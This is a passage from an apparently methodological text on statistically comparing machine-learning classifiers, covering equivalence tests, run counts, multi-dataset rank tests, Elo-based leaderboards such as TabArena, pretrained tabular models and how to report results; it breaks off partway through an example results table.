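Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, worked out how many runs an equivalence claim needs. In their model, each run's true score differs from the method's average because of the random seed, with variance *σ*². The measured score also differs from the true one because the test set is limited, with variance *v*. If every run has its own fresh test set, the two variances add up. For methods with the same variance and no true difference, the number of runs per method for 80% power is

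$$
n \ge \frac{2(\sigma^2+v)(1.645+1.282)^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{17.1\,(\sigma^2+v)}{\delta^2}
$$

Here *δ* is the equivalence margin. The 1.645 comes from the one-sided 5% tests, and the 1.282 allows a 10% chance of failure at each end of the margin. Halving the margin quadruples the required number of runs. A small correction for estimating the variance usually adds a run or two. Knopov and Shvai advise using at least five runs, whatever the formula gives.

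They developed the method after an earlier study by Knopov, which trained image networks in two ways and ran each twice. The study measured how well the networks told ordinary test images from images of other kinds, using AUC (the area under the ROC curve), here the probability of ranking a random image of another kind above a random ordinary one. The averages were 0.702 and 0.708, a difference within the margin of 0.01, but the 90% interval for the difference extended beyond that margin in both directions, from −0.032 to 0.043.

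With only two runs per method, the experiment had almost no chance of showing equivalence. At the observed standard deviation of 0.008, a typical interval would extend about 0.023 on either side of the measured difference, more than twice the equivalence margin. In simulations based on these runs, the test showed equivalence only about 3% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take 12 runs per method if the two methods were exactly equal, and about 42 if the true difference was the observed 0.0056.

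The figure of 12 is rough because two runs per method give a very poor estimate of the standard deviation. Knopov and Shvai calculate that the right number could be anywhere from four to several thousand.

### Using the formula for accuracy

The same formula works for accuracy, where *v* is the binomial variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. But researchers usually test all runs on the same examples. In that case, only the variance observed between runs belongs in the formula, because adding the binomial term would count noise that doesn't vary between them.

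The network in the earlier example had 20 uncertain test examples, and its scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Comparing two such networks on that test set with a margin of one point takes about 22 runs of each. If every run used a new test set of 200 examples, the standard deviation would be about 2.1 points, and the comparison would take about 78 runs of each.

The smaller number supports a narrower claim, because with a shared test set the researcher can conclude only that the networks are equivalent on those 200 examples. If the examples happen to suit one network, they suit it in every run, so the researcher can't detect this from the variation between runs.

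### Checks on real training runs

Knopov and Shvai tested the formula on 1,000 small networks that differed only in their random seeds. The networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 images averaged 48.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and a few did much worse than the rest. The researchers drew two random groups from this collection to compare a method with itself, so the true difference was zero.

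For a margin of 1.73 points, the formula gave a sample size of 12 runs per group and a predicted power of 83%. The test showed equivalence in 79% of draws. When the researchers shifted one group's scores by exactly the margin, the test wrongly showed equivalence at most 5.5% of the time.

They also used the MultiBERTs, 25 copies of the language model BERT, each trained from scratch with a different seed. After further training, how much accuracy varied between runs depended heavily on the task. On a sentiment task, the standard deviation was 0.5 points, and five runs per method would be enough for a one-point margin. On RTE, a small task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the standard deviation was 6.1 points, and the same margin would need 636 runs per method.

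The table shows some of their comparisons on matched seeds, with a margin of one point. The sentiment task is SST-2, and MNLI is a much larger task similar to RTE.

| Comparison | Pairs of runs | Mean difference | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two training algorithms, CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.02 points | −0.80 to 0.77 | equivalent |
| Two learning rates, MNLI | 25 | 0.40 points | 0.28 to 0.52 | different, but equivalent within the margin |
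| Two learning rates, SST-2 | 25 | 0.84 points | 0.67 to 1.01 | different, equivalence not shown |
| Two learning rates, RTE | 25 | 9.83 points | 7.37 to 12.29 | different by more than the margin |
| Shorter and longer initial training, RTE | 5 | 4.04 points | −1.34 to 9.43 | undecided |

The MNLI result shows that a difference can be statistically significant and too small to matter. The CIFAR-10 result depended on having all ten pairs. With only two pairs, the test would have shown equivalence for 4% of the possible choices of pairs.

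A researcher who doesn't know the standard deviation can run a small pilot first. In the CIFAR-10 collection, sizing the experiment from five pilot runs per method gave only 60% to 66% power instead of the intended 80%, because a small pilot often underestimates the variance and misses the rare bad runs. Using an upper 80% confidence limit for the variance raised the power to between 78% and 80%, but needed about 50% more runs. For a pilot of this size, that limit is about 1.7 times the estimated variance. The pilot runs should not count towards the final test.

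The method can fail when training occasionally breaks down completely. If 5% of runs fail, there is a 77% chance that a set of five runs will include no failures, so an unreliable classifier can look equivalent to a reliable one.

### The Bayesian alternative

Benavoli and colleagues prefer to calculate the probability that two classifiers are practically equal. They call the range of negligible gaps the region of practical equivalence, and for accuracy they suggest one percentage point in either direction. If all gaps are equally plausible before the experiment, the probabilities of different gaps afterwards follow a *t* distribution with the mean and standard error used in the corrected t-test.

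For the invented example, this gives a 66% probability that the network is better by more than one point, a 31% probability that the gap is within one point, and a 3% probability that the forest is better by more than one point. Benavoli and colleagues draw a conclusion only when one of these probabilities exceeds 95%, so the result is undecided. That threshold follows if a wrong decision is 20 times as bad as no decision.

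They compared five classifiers in pairs on 54 datasets, making 540 comparisons. The corrected t-test found no significant difference in 341 of them, but the probability of practical equivalence was above 95% in only 74 of those 341. Forty of those 74 compared two versions of the same decision tree. Of the 199 significant differences, 142 were very probably larger than one point, 6 were very probably smaller, and 51 were undecided.

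These probabilities are easier to interpret than p-values, and they show how close the evidence comes to each conclusion. But they depend on the starting assumptions and on the same approximation for overlapping splits as the corrected t-test, and they don't guarantee a 5% error rate. With these starting assumptions, the 95% rule is slightly stricter than two one-sided tests because it requires the probabilities beyond both ends of the margin to total less than 5%, while the tests allow up to 5% at each end.

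### What can three seeds show?

Many researchers can run a large network only about three times. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) proposed a cautious rule for this situation. The researcher trains both methods with the same three seeds and calculates the paired differences. The new method counts as better only if a bootstrap confidence interval lies entirely above zero and a sign-flip test gives a p-value below 0.05.

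The sign-flip test calculates how often the average difference would be at least as large, in either direction, if each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. Three differences have only 2³ = 8 combinations of signs. Even if the new method does better in all three comparisons, two of the eight combinations are at least as extreme, so the exact p-value cannot fall below 2/8, or 0.25. Under Du's rule, three seeds can therefore never be enough to establish an improvement, however large it is. In one text-classification experiment, the average gain was 1.03 points with a bootstrap interval from 0.76 to 1.20, but the p-value was 0.24. This is slightly below 0.25 because Du estimated it from randomly drawn signs instead of counting all eight combinations.

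Du suggests that five or more seeds let the rule detect moderate effects, but with five seeds the sign-flip test's smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, so the rule needs at least six. Dropping the test would make the rule too lenient, because with three seeds the bootstrap interval lies above zero whenever all three differences are positive. If the methods were equally good, that would happen by chance in one experiment out of eight.

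Du's experiments don't measure how often the rule is wrong, because in the "no improvement" case both methods were identical and used identical seeds, so every difference was exactly zero. The rule prevents researchers from claiming too much after three runs, but "not significant" was the only possible result, so it isn't evidence that the methods are equal. With three seeds, reporting the three differences without any claim about significance is more informative.

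### Choosing the margin

The margin should come from the decision that depends on the result. Suppose a company classifies 100,000 documents a year, each error costs $5 to correct, and the network costs $5,000 a year more to run than the forest. Each percentage point of accuracy prevents 1,000 errors and saves $5,000, so the network saves money overall only if it leads by more than one point. The company would choose the forest whether it is better or just as good, so it needs only a one-sided test, called a non-inferiority test, to rule out a network lead of one point or more.

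Published margins are often less well justified. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) used a margin of 10 points in success rate for an experiment with 40 tasks, but its archived materials contain no justification based on cost or power. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) set its margin at twice a tolerance measured in its own data. This is less arbitrary, but variation in the data doesn't show that differences smaller than the margin are harmless. Knopov and Shvai argue that the margin should be the smallest difference that would change a practical decision, whether or not the experiment can detect it.

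One point is also too large a margin for some tasks. If one classifier misreads 0.2% of postal codes and another 0.1%, the gap is only 0.1 points, but the first sends twice as much mail to the wrong place.

Label errors can also affect the comparison. If 3% of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong at random, a true gap of 1.5 points shrinks only to about 1.4. Systematic errors are more serious, because a classifier is scored as correct when it reproduces the annotators' mistakes. In the invented dataset, 3% would be 30 examples, twice the network's lead of 15 per 1,000. The researcher can check for this cheaply by having experts relabel only the examples on which exactly one classifier matched the original label, without telling them what either predicted.

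### Do small gains survive in use?

A classifier's lead on the test set may also shrink on new data. Hand (2006) argued in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* that complex classifiers often gain so little over simple ones that changes in the data, label errors and uncertainty about how much each kind of misclassification matters can cancel the gain.

His main example used 92,258 personal loans from a British bank. He trained a decision tree and linear discriminant analysis, a simple method with straight class boundaries, on half of the first 5,000 customers, then tested both on later ones. The tree did better at first, but its lead had faded by about the 40,000th customer. Because each loan lasted two years, the bank would not have known how the first 5,000 loans turned out until about then, so the tree would have lost its advantage just as the bank began to use it.

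Hand also compared linear discriminant analysis with the best published result on ten datasets. It achieved at least 85% of the best method's improvement over always guessing the most common class. Friedman (2006) pointed out in *Comment* that on more than half of these datasets it also made at least 45% more errors than the best method. Both can be true of the same results, as in the invented example, where softmax regression achieves 93% of the network's improvement over guessing but makes 47% more errors.

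Friedman agreed that unrepresentative data is a serious problem, but he saw no general reason for older, simpler methods to cope with it better. A modern method can also produce a simple model if the researcher penalises complexity more strongly. In his *Rejoinder* (2006), Hand accepted that error ratios may be the right measure for reading postal codes, where the data probably changes little. He still thought a researcher who doesn't know what will change has no reason to expect a heavily penalised modern method to do better than a simple one. He added that statistical significance doesn't help if the test data comes from the wrong population.

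Stine (2006), in *Comment*, wanted more real examples and noted that even a small improvement may be worth a lot of money. But he described a model for choosing job applicants that passed its validation tests and then disappointed in use. By the time the company used it, the economy had changed, and the company had redesigned its application form around the questions that were important in the model.

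Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, recommended measuring some of this uncertainty by plotting each classifier's expected cost for every combination of error costs and class frequencies. On a Japanese credit dataset, a decision tree with a single question had the lower expected cost over part of the range, and a full tree did over the rest. But Holte agreed that this method doesn't cover changes within a class, such as a new kind of borrower.

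The results from one bank's loans show that a lead on a random split may not last, though they can't show that simple models generally last longer. The researcher can check by training on older data and testing on several later periods. If the network's lead falls steadily from 1.5 points to zero over its time in use, the lead averages 0.75 points. The company that needs an average lead of one point should keep the forest, even if the initial lead is statistically significant.

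### When to choose the simpler classifier

If two classifiers are equivalent within a sensible margin, cost and ease of use should usually decide between them. Simple models are often cheaper to run and easier to explain, and explainability can be a legal requirement in credit scoring. Gayler (2006), in *Comment*, explained that credit scorers also value stability. Their oldest training data is often three years old when a model goes into use, and the model may stay in use for another three to five years. As a compromise, Gayler suggested fitting a linear model first and then using a tree to predict what it misses, so that most of the prediction comes from the more stable linear model.

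Holte recommended starting with the simplest classifiers and trying more complex ones only if those aren't good enough. On one dataset, a single question raised a tree's accuracy from 33.3% to 91.9%, and a second level of questions raised it only to 95.7%. But on four of his 15 datasets, the second level improved accuracy by more than the first, so stopping early can miss a large gain.

Equal average accuracy does not make two classifiers equally good if they fail on different cases. In Knopov's study of image networks, the two training methods had similar average scores, but one was ahead by 0.028 on one of the five sets of outside images and behind by 0.012 on another. A hospital choosing between two equally accurate classifiers should check how many patients each one misses and whether those patients belong to a particular group.

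In the invented comparison, a researcher could reasonably choose the forest because it uses fewer resources and the network's advantage is uncertain. But the experiment didn't show that the two are equally accurate, and the network's lead could still be more than three points.

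## What happens when the comparison covers many datasets?

Even if we were certain that the network beat the forest in the invented example, the result would apply only to that dataset. On another dataset the forest might be more accurate, because the gap between two classifiers depends on the number of examples, the noise in the labels and the shape of the true pattern. Huang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions*, found that the neural network TabFM predicted changes in companies' earnings more accurately than several tree-based models. But Huang warned that this was a single task and that no kind of model is likely to be best on every task.

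To support a claim about classifiers in general, a researcher needs to test them on a sample of datasets. Each dataset counts as one observation, however many times the researcher splits it. Suppose the network's true lead over the forest varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each split adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. With *D* datasets and *K* splits of each, the standard error of the average lead is √(3²/*D* + 2²/(*DK*)). The table shows four ways to divide 100 paired runs among datasets.

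| Datasets | Splits of each | Standard error of the average lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3.01 points |
| 10 | 10 | 0.97 points |
| 50 | 2 | 0.47 points |
| 100 | 1 | 0.36 points |

The formula treats splits of the same dataset as independent, so it even flatters the designs with many splits.

### Average ranks and the Friedman test

The next table adds five more invented datasets to the original one, dataset A. Each cell gives a classifier's mean accuracy, with its rank on that dataset in brackets.

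| Dataset | Network | Forest | Support vector machine | Softmax regression | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90.5% (1) | 89.0% (2) | 88.5% (3) | 86.0% (4) | 83.0% (5) |
| B | 78.0% (3) | 81.0% (1) | 79.0% (2) | 76.5% (4) | 74.0% (5) |
| C | 95.5% (2) | 95.0% (3) | 96.0% (1) | 94.0% (4) | 91.0% (5) |
| D | 70.0% (4) | 74.0% (1) | 71.0% (3) | 72.0% (2) | 69.0% (5) |
| E | 88.0% (1) | 85.5% (3) | 87.0% (2) | 83.0% (4) | 82.0% (5) |
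| F | 84.0% (2) | 86.0% (1) | 82.5% (4) | 79.0% (5) | 83.0% (3) |
| Average rank | 2.17 | 1.83 | 2.50 | 3.83 | 4.67 |

Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, argued against averaging accuracies across datasets. A gain of one point means something different at 70% accuracy than at 99%, and one unusual dataset can dominate the average. He recommended ranking the classifiers within each dataset and then averaging each classifier's ranks. Tied classifiers each receive the average of the positions they occupy.

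If all five classifiers were equally good, their average ranks would all be close to 3. The Friedman test measures how far they are from this. With *N* datasets, *k* classifiers and average ranks *R*<sub>j</sub>, the statistic is

$$
\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_j R_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right] = 2.4\,(50.78 - 45) = 13.9
$$

A chi-squared distribution with *k* − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.008. This approximation is rough with only six datasets, but 13.9 is far above the 9.5 needed for significance. The five classifiers are therefore not all equally good.

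The Friedman test doesn't identify which ones differ. For that, Demšar described the Nemenyi test, which counts two classifiers as different if their average ranks are at least a "critical difference" apart:

$$
\mathrm{CD} = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}} = 2.728\sqrt{\frac{30}{36}} = 2.49
$$

The constant *q* comes from a table and adjusts for testing all ten pairs. The decision tree differs significantly from the forest (2.83 ranks apart) and, narrowly, from the network (2.50 ranks apart). No other pair differs significantly.

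### The signed-rank test for two classifiers

Demšar recommended the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two classifiers. The researcher calculates the difference between the two classifiers' scores on each dataset, ranks the differences by absolute size, and adds up the ranks separately for the datasets each classifier won.

| Dataset | Network minus forest | Rank by size |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1.5 points | 2 |
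| B | −3.0 points | 5 |
| C | +0.5 points | 1 |
| D | −4.0 points | 6 |
| E | +2.5 points | 4 |
| F | −2.0 points | 3 |

The ranks of the network's three wins add up to 7, and those of the forest's three wins add up to 14. If the classifiers were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one, so all 2⁶ = 64 combinations of signs would be equally likely. In 36 of them the totals are at least as uneven as 7 and 14, so the p-value is 36/64, or 0.56. Although the network led on dataset A, there is no clear difference between the classifiers across the six datasets.

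Six is also the smallest number of datasets that can give a significant result. If one classifier wins on all six, the p-value is 2/64, or 0.03. With five datasets, it would be 0.06. A researcher who tests all ten pairs of classifiers and applies the Bonferroni correction needs at least nine datasets.

Counting every split as an observation to get around this limit repeats the error of the ordinary t-test. The forest leads by an average of 0.75 points across the six datasets, and a t-test on the six differences gives a p-value of about 0.5. If each dataset had ten splits, and the differences within each dataset had a standard deviation of 2 points, a t-test on all 60 differences would give a p-value of 0.06. With 100 splits per dataset, the p-value would be less than 0.0001, although the researcher would have learned almost nothing new about other datasets.

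### A verdict that depends on the other classifiers

Average ranks have an odd property: whether two classifiers differ can depend on which others the study includes. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2016) raised this objection in *Should We Really Use Post-Hoc Tests Based on Mean-Ranks?*

In the invented table, for example, softmax regression ranked between the network and the decision tree on datasets A, B, C and E. If the researcher had left it out, the gap between the network's and the tree's average ranks would have shrunk from 2.50 to 1.83, which is below the critical difference of 1.91 for four classifiers. The network is therefore significantly better than the decision tree only if the study includes softmax regression, even though both classifiers' accuracies are the same either way.

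This also allows manipulation. A researcher can add weak variants that usually rank between a favoured method and its rival, which widens the gap in their ranks. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili recommended testing each pair with the signed-rank test, or a plain count of wins, since these use only the two classifiers' results. The network beats the decision tree on all six datasets, so the signed-rank test gives a p-value of 0.03 whether or not softmax regression is in the comparison. That still isn't significant after a correction for ten pairs, which is reasonable given how little six datasets can show.

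### The Bayesian alternative

In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli and colleagues extended their method for practical equivalence to several datasets. In their hierarchical model, each dataset has its own true accuracy gap, drawn from a common distribution. The model estimates the gaps and the distribution together, which moves a noisy estimate for one dataset towards the overall average.

A simpler calculation shows the kind of answer this gives. It treats the six measured differences as exact, assumes the true gaps are normally distributed, and uses an uninformative prior for their mean and spread. Classifiers within one point of each other count as practically equivalent.

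| Outcome | Probability for the average gap | Probability for the next dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Network better by more than one point | 8% | 28% |
| Gap within one point | 51% | 25% |
| Forest better by more than one point | 41% | 47% |

With more datasets, the first column would converge on one answer, but the second might never do so because the true gap varies from one dataset to another. Someone choosing a classifier for a new problem needs the second column, which a significance test doesn't provide. The calculation assumes that the new dataset resembles the six in the sample, but researchers rarely draw their datasets at random from a well-defined population.

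### What Elo ratings hide

Public leaderboards often compare dozens of methods at once and summarise the results as Elo ratings, which originated in chess. In Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, the ratings cover a benchmark for tables of data that its maintainers keep updating. Every pair of methods plays a "match", which the one with the lower error wins. The ratings are the numbers that best fit the results under the rule

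$$
P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}
$$

A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 76% of matches, and a lead of 400 means winning about 91%. TabArena fixes the rating of a random forest with default settings at 1,000. Kong, Ilan and colleagues (2026) explain in *TabFM* that each match covers one split of one dataset and that the fit gives every dataset equal weight.

Elo does not account for the size of a win. Suppose classifier A beats B by 0.1 points on nine datasets and loses by 10 points on a tenth. A's Elo rating will be about 380 points higher than B's, even though its average accuracy is 0.9 points lower. In the invented table, the network and the forest each win on three datasets, so their ratings would be equal if only these two were compared.

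The rating scale also depends on the leaderboard. LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees, has a rating of about 1,410 on TabArena and 1,150 on another benchmark, BeyondArena. The two ratings aren't comparable because BeyondArena uses different datasets and a different reference program, XGBoost, whose rating is set to 1,000.

TabArena therefore also reports "improvability", the percentage by which a method's error would have to fall to match the best method on each dataset, averaged over datasets. If the best error rate is 10% and a method's is 12.5%, its improvability is 20%. Evaluma's *Distance from the Best* explains that Elo measures how often a model wins, while improvability measures how far it is from the best. However, improvability can make small gaps look large. If the best error rate is 0.1% and a method's is 0.2%, its improvability is 50%, although the gap is only 0.1 percentage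 points.

### Neural networks against trees, 2022 to 2023

Researchers have long disagreed about whether neural networks can match tree-based models on tabular data, and their answers have varied with the datasets and the evaluation protocol.

*Tabular Data: Deep Learning Is Not All You Need* (Shwartz-Ziv and Armon, 2022) found that boosted trees generally beat several recent networks, which did worse on datasets that their original papers hadn't used. *Why Do Tree-Based Models Still Outperform Deep Learning on Typical Tabular Data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) also found that trees did better on medium-sized datasets. *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (McElfresh and colleagues, 2023) found that the gap was negligible on many datasets, and that light tuning of the trees often mattered more than the choice between trees and networks.

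The next table uses Erickson and colleagues' comparison of earlier benchmarks. Its last column counts the datasets that meet TabArena's own criteria.

| Study | Datasets | Test splits per dataset | Settings tried per model | Datasets meeting TabArena's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shwartz-Ziv and Armon | 11 | 1 or 3 | up to 1,000 | 1 |
| Grinsztajn and colleagues | 47 | 1 to 5 | up to 400 | 12 |
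| McElfresh and colleagues | 196 | 10 | up to 30, within 10 hours | 13 |
| TabArena | 51 | 9 or 30 | 200, plus the default | 51 |

Tuning was lightest in the study with the most datasets and heaviest in the one with the fewest. The studies also compared different models, so the table alone doesn't show which difference explains their different conclusions. Of the 13 earlier benchmarks in the full comparison, five used a single test split for every dataset, and nine used a single validation set for every dataset to choose settings.

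### TabArena

Erickson and colleagues checked 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks by hand and kept 51, of which 38 are classification tasks and 13 are regression tasks. They removed duplicates, tables derived from images, tables generated by a formula, and data with built-in leaks. They also left out datasets where random splitting would be wrong, such as those ordered in time, and training sets with fewer than 500 or more than 250,000 examples. Some datasets had the same name in several benchmarks but different features or targets, so comparing published scores on them would have been invalid.

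For datasets with fewer than 2,500 examples, where results are noisiest, they ran 3-fold cross-validation ten times, which gives 30 test scores per method. For larger ones they ran it three times, which gives nine.

Most models were tested with their default settings and 200 random ones, drawn from ranges that came from the models' developers where possible. The best setting was selected by eight-fold cross-validation inside each training set, with a limit of one hour per setting on each training set. The experiment trained about 25 million models and took the equivalent of 15 years of computing.

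The ranking depended on whether the predictions of several settings of each model were combined after the search. When Erickson and colleagues kept only the best setting of each model, CatBoost, a program for boosted trees, came first. When they combined several settings of the same model, with weights chosen on validation data, a neural network called TabM came first, LightGBM second, another network called RealMLP third and CatBoost fourth.

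This is stronger evidence about the effect of the protocol than the history is, because the datasets and models stayed the same. Which ranking applies depends on whether the user can run several settings of a model for each prediction.

Inner cross-validation also affected the results. By default, TabArena averages the predictions of the eight models from its eight inner folds. When the researchers used a single validation set instead, every model did considerably worse, and the ranking shifted in favour of models that already contain an ensemble. A study that tunes with one validation set may therefore underrate a single network compared with a forest, which is already an ensemble of trees.

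TabArena has limits. All entries for a model use the same 200 random settings, so the results don't show how much they depend on luck in the search. Several of TabArena's developers also created models in the comparison, including RealMLP, and they disclosed this.

TabArena also offers a smaller version, TabArena-Lite, with one split per dataset, and suggests that a new model deserves publication if it beats the others on at least one dataset. That bar is very low, because a new model exactly as good as 16 existing ones would come first on at least one of 51 datasets about 95% of the time if chance decided every winner.

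### OmniTabBench

*OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) took the opposite approach, covering 3,030 datasets with little work on each. The researchers used a language model to identify the prediction task from the descriptions of 8,558 public datasets, then applied automatic rules to remove unsuitable tables and duplicates. They ran every model with default or standard settings on a single 80/20 split of each dataset, always with random seed 42.

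One split per dataset can be enough for an average over thousands of datasets, because the noise largely cancels out, but it is a weak basis for naming the winner on any one dataset. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless counted winners and compared the properties of the datasets that each family won. The tables won by neural networks tended to be larger and have more categories, while those won by boosted trees tended to have more skewed features. These patterns may be real, but misidentified winners will have made them less clear.

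The last filter is more worrying, because a benchmark shouldn't choose its datasets by the scores of the models it compares. The researchers kept a dataset only if at least one of four models in the comparison scored between 0.1 and 0.9, where 1 is perfect. The four were LightGBM, a simple neural network, RealMLP and TabPFN, a network trained in advance on artificial tables. This filter reduced 3,847 datasets to 3,030. A dataset where all four scored 0.92 was removed, even if CatBoost scored 0.85 or 0.99 there. It isn't clear which models this favoured.

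On the 1,815 datasets small enough for TabPFN, boosted trees won 31.6%, ordinary neural networks 33.9% and TabPFN 34.5%. Jiang and colleagues concluded that there is no dominant winner. However, each family's score on a dataset was the best test score of any of its members, and there were four ordinary networks and three boosted-tree programs but only one TabPFN. If all eight models had been equally likely to win, ordinary networks would have won about 50% of the datasets, boosted trees 37.5% and TabPFN 12.5%. TabPFN won almost three times that share and also had the best average rank, so the results are better evidence for it than the near-equal percentages alone.

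The study also found that the models' ranks fluctuated widely across random subsets of fewer than 50 datasets, and some networks or boosted trees occasionally ranked first. The six datasets in the invented table are far too few to rank similar classifiers.

### Pretrained models lead in late 2026

TabPFN is one of several pretrained tabular models, also called tabular foundation models. Developers train a large network once, often on millions of artificial tables. A user then gives the network a new table of labelled and unlabelled examples, and it predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. In a comparison, the labelled examples act as the training set, so the same repeated splits work as for any other classifier.

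The best of these models now clearly lead tuned boosted trees on TabArena. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes an October 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard, with 99 entries. The last column below applies the Elo formula to the ratings.

| Entry | Elo | 95% interval | Expected wins against LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained) | 1,957 | 1,858 to 2,118 | 96% |
| LimiX-2 (pretrained) | 1,948 | 1,865 to 2,076 | 96% |
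| TabPFN-3.5 (pretrained) | 1,859 | 1,794 to 1,961 | 93% |
| TabFM (pretrained) | 1,781 | 1,683 to 1,883 | 89% |
| RealMLP, tuned and combined | 1,476 | 1,435 to 1,519 | 59% |
| LightGBM, tuned and combined | 1,411 | 1,384 to 1,437 | – |
| Plain neural network, tuned | 1,202 | 1,157 to 1,245 | 23% |
| Random forest, tuned | 1,138 | 1,090 to 1,186 | 17% |
| Linear model, tuned | 949 | 832 to 1,017 | 7% |

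The gap between the pretrained models and LightGBM is much wider than the intervals, but the ranking of the top models is uncertain. Kumo-Tabular leads overall, while LimiX-2 leads on the 38 classification datasets. AIMultiple, an industry research site, compared 13 models on 19 datasets and found no significant difference among the top five, which were all pretrained.

Much of the evidence comes from developers testing their own models, and several have reported first place:

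- Prior Labs published *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) on 14 September. Its most accurate version, which spends extra computation on each prediction, ranked first of 89 entries.
- Two days later, 凤凰网's *稳准智能联合清华发布Limix-2* (2026), a Chinese news report, announced first place for LimiX-2, which a company developed with Tsinghua University.
- At Google, Kong and colleagues ranked TabFM first among pretrained models with default settings.
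- In November, Kong (2026), in *Mitra-v2*, reported that Amazon's model of that name led the single models. The October snapshot had it ninth.
- Also in November, *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) put the largest of NVIDIA's models first of 97 single-model entries, almost level with LimiX-2 in direct matches.

These reports compared different sets of models on different dates, so they don't necessarily contradict one another, but no single report is enough to choose a model by. The October snapshot is more useful for comparing the top-ranked models because Cheng and colleagues ranked their own model only eleventh. Five of TabArena's seven original authors also contributed to TabPFN-3.5, although two models from rival developers rank above it there.

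The overall lead over boosted trees doesn't depend on any one developer, since Prior Labs, Google, NVIDIA, and Cheng and colleagues all found it. Developers may still choose between versions of a model by their scores on the same 51 public datasets, which would make the ratings somewhat too high.

The lead also shrinks on harder data. BeyondArena has 142 datasets, some of which require predictions for new groups or later dates. The ratings in the October snapshot imply that TabFM would beat LightGBM in 89% of matches on TabArena but only 67% on BeyondArena. *TabPFN-3.5* reports that tuned and combined neural networks still do best on BeyondArena's grouped, time-ordered and very large datasets. *TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026) found that pretrained models were the strongest family on 94 biomedical datasets, but that trees and tuned networks remained competitive and often won when computing time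 was limited.

### If the only neural network is a small one

Many studies that compare a neural network with classical classifiers include only a small network trained from scratch. The October snapshot suggests that such a network usually performs about as well as a random forest. The tuned plain network would beat the tuned forest in about 59% of matches, so neither a narrow lead like the one in the invented example nor a narrow defeat would be surprising.

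TabPFN-3.5 is also a neural network and would beat the plain one about 98% of the time, so a loss for the plain network wouldn't show that trees are better than neural networks on tables of data. Even if the small network won, that wouldn't show it is the best choice, because the plain network's error would have to fall by 21% on average to match the best method on each dataset. TabArena measures error with AUC and similar scores, but if the same percentage applied to the invented network's error rate, that rate would fall from 9.5% to 7.5%, a 2-point gain that is larger than the network's lead over the forest.

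A study that aims to find the most accurate classifier for a table of 1,000 examples should therefore include a pretrained model and boosted trees. Running both need not take much computing. On a machine with a powerful graphics processor, TabPFN-3.5 needs about two seconds per 1,000 training examples with its default settings, while tuning and combining LightGBM models takes about seven minutes, according to *TabPFN-3.5*.

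A study can still compare only the original five classifiers, for example because users need a model that runs on a small device. Its conclusion should then name the particular network it tested. TabArena can't replace such a study, because the October snapshot has no entry for a support vector machine or a single decision tree.

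## What should the published report contain?

A paper's conclusion should be no broader than its experiment, and readers can check this only if the paper describes the experiment fully. Most of the information they need fits in a few sentences and one table.

### Two versions of the same result

Many papers would sum up the invented comparison like this:

> Our network outperforms all baselines with 90.5% accuracy.

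Krishnamachari discusses a similar sentence about scheduling jobs on a computer and points out that it fits three different situations: a real improvement, one lucky seed, or an unrealistic test. Readers can't tell which. The invented results support this version:

> On ten random stratified 80/20 splits of 1,000 examples, each with a new random seed, the network's mean accuracy was 90.5% and the random forest's was 89.0%, a mean lead of 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2, corrected for overlapping splits). We tried 50 random settings for every classifier and chose among them by five-fold cross-validation inside each training set. The network was more accurate than softmax regression and the decision tree. We could not determine which of the network, the forest and the support vector machine is most accurate on this dataset.

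| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| The number and kind of splits | Readers can see how much data trained each model and that the test examples changed between runs. |
| A new seed each time | The spread includes luck in training as well as luck in the data. |
| The forest's score | An accuracy of 90.5% means little without the score of the closest rival. |
| The lead and its interval | The network could plausibly be about one point worse than the forest. |
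| The correction for overlap | Without it, the interval would be too narrow and would wrongly seem to rule out a tie. |
| 50 settings for every classifier | Readers can rule out a larger search as the reason for the network's lead. |
| Two named classifiers instead of "all baselines" | The network's lead is statistically significant over only these two. |
| "On this dataset" | Ten splits of one dataset are not evidence about other datasets. |

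Writing that the network and the forest "performed equally well" would be just as wrong, because the experiment didn't show equivalence either. Krishnamachari also recommends a short passage on where a method does not help. For this experiment, the researcher could add that the network did worse than the forest on two of the ten splits.

Spin is wording that makes results look better than they are. *Systematic review finds "Spin" practices and poor reporting standards* (2023) examined 152 studies of clinical prediction models based on machine learning and found spin among them. Only 13 of the studies cited a reporting guideline.

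### A results table and its caption

A reader should be able to understand the table without searching the text. This example uses the invented results, with made-up standard deviations for the last three classifiers. The times assume 30 seconds to train a network once and one second for any other classifier.

> **Table 1.** Accuracy on 1,000 examples in four equally common classes. Always guessing the same class gives 25%. Accuracies are means over ten random stratified 80/20 splits, each with a new seed, and "±" is the standard deviation across splits. The network's lead is the mean paired difference, with a 95% interval from the corrected resampled t-test. The intervals are not adjusted for multiple comparisons. Computing time includes tuning. No runs failed.

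| Classifier | Accuracy | Network's lead (95% interval) | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 90.5 ± 2.2% | – | 21 hours |
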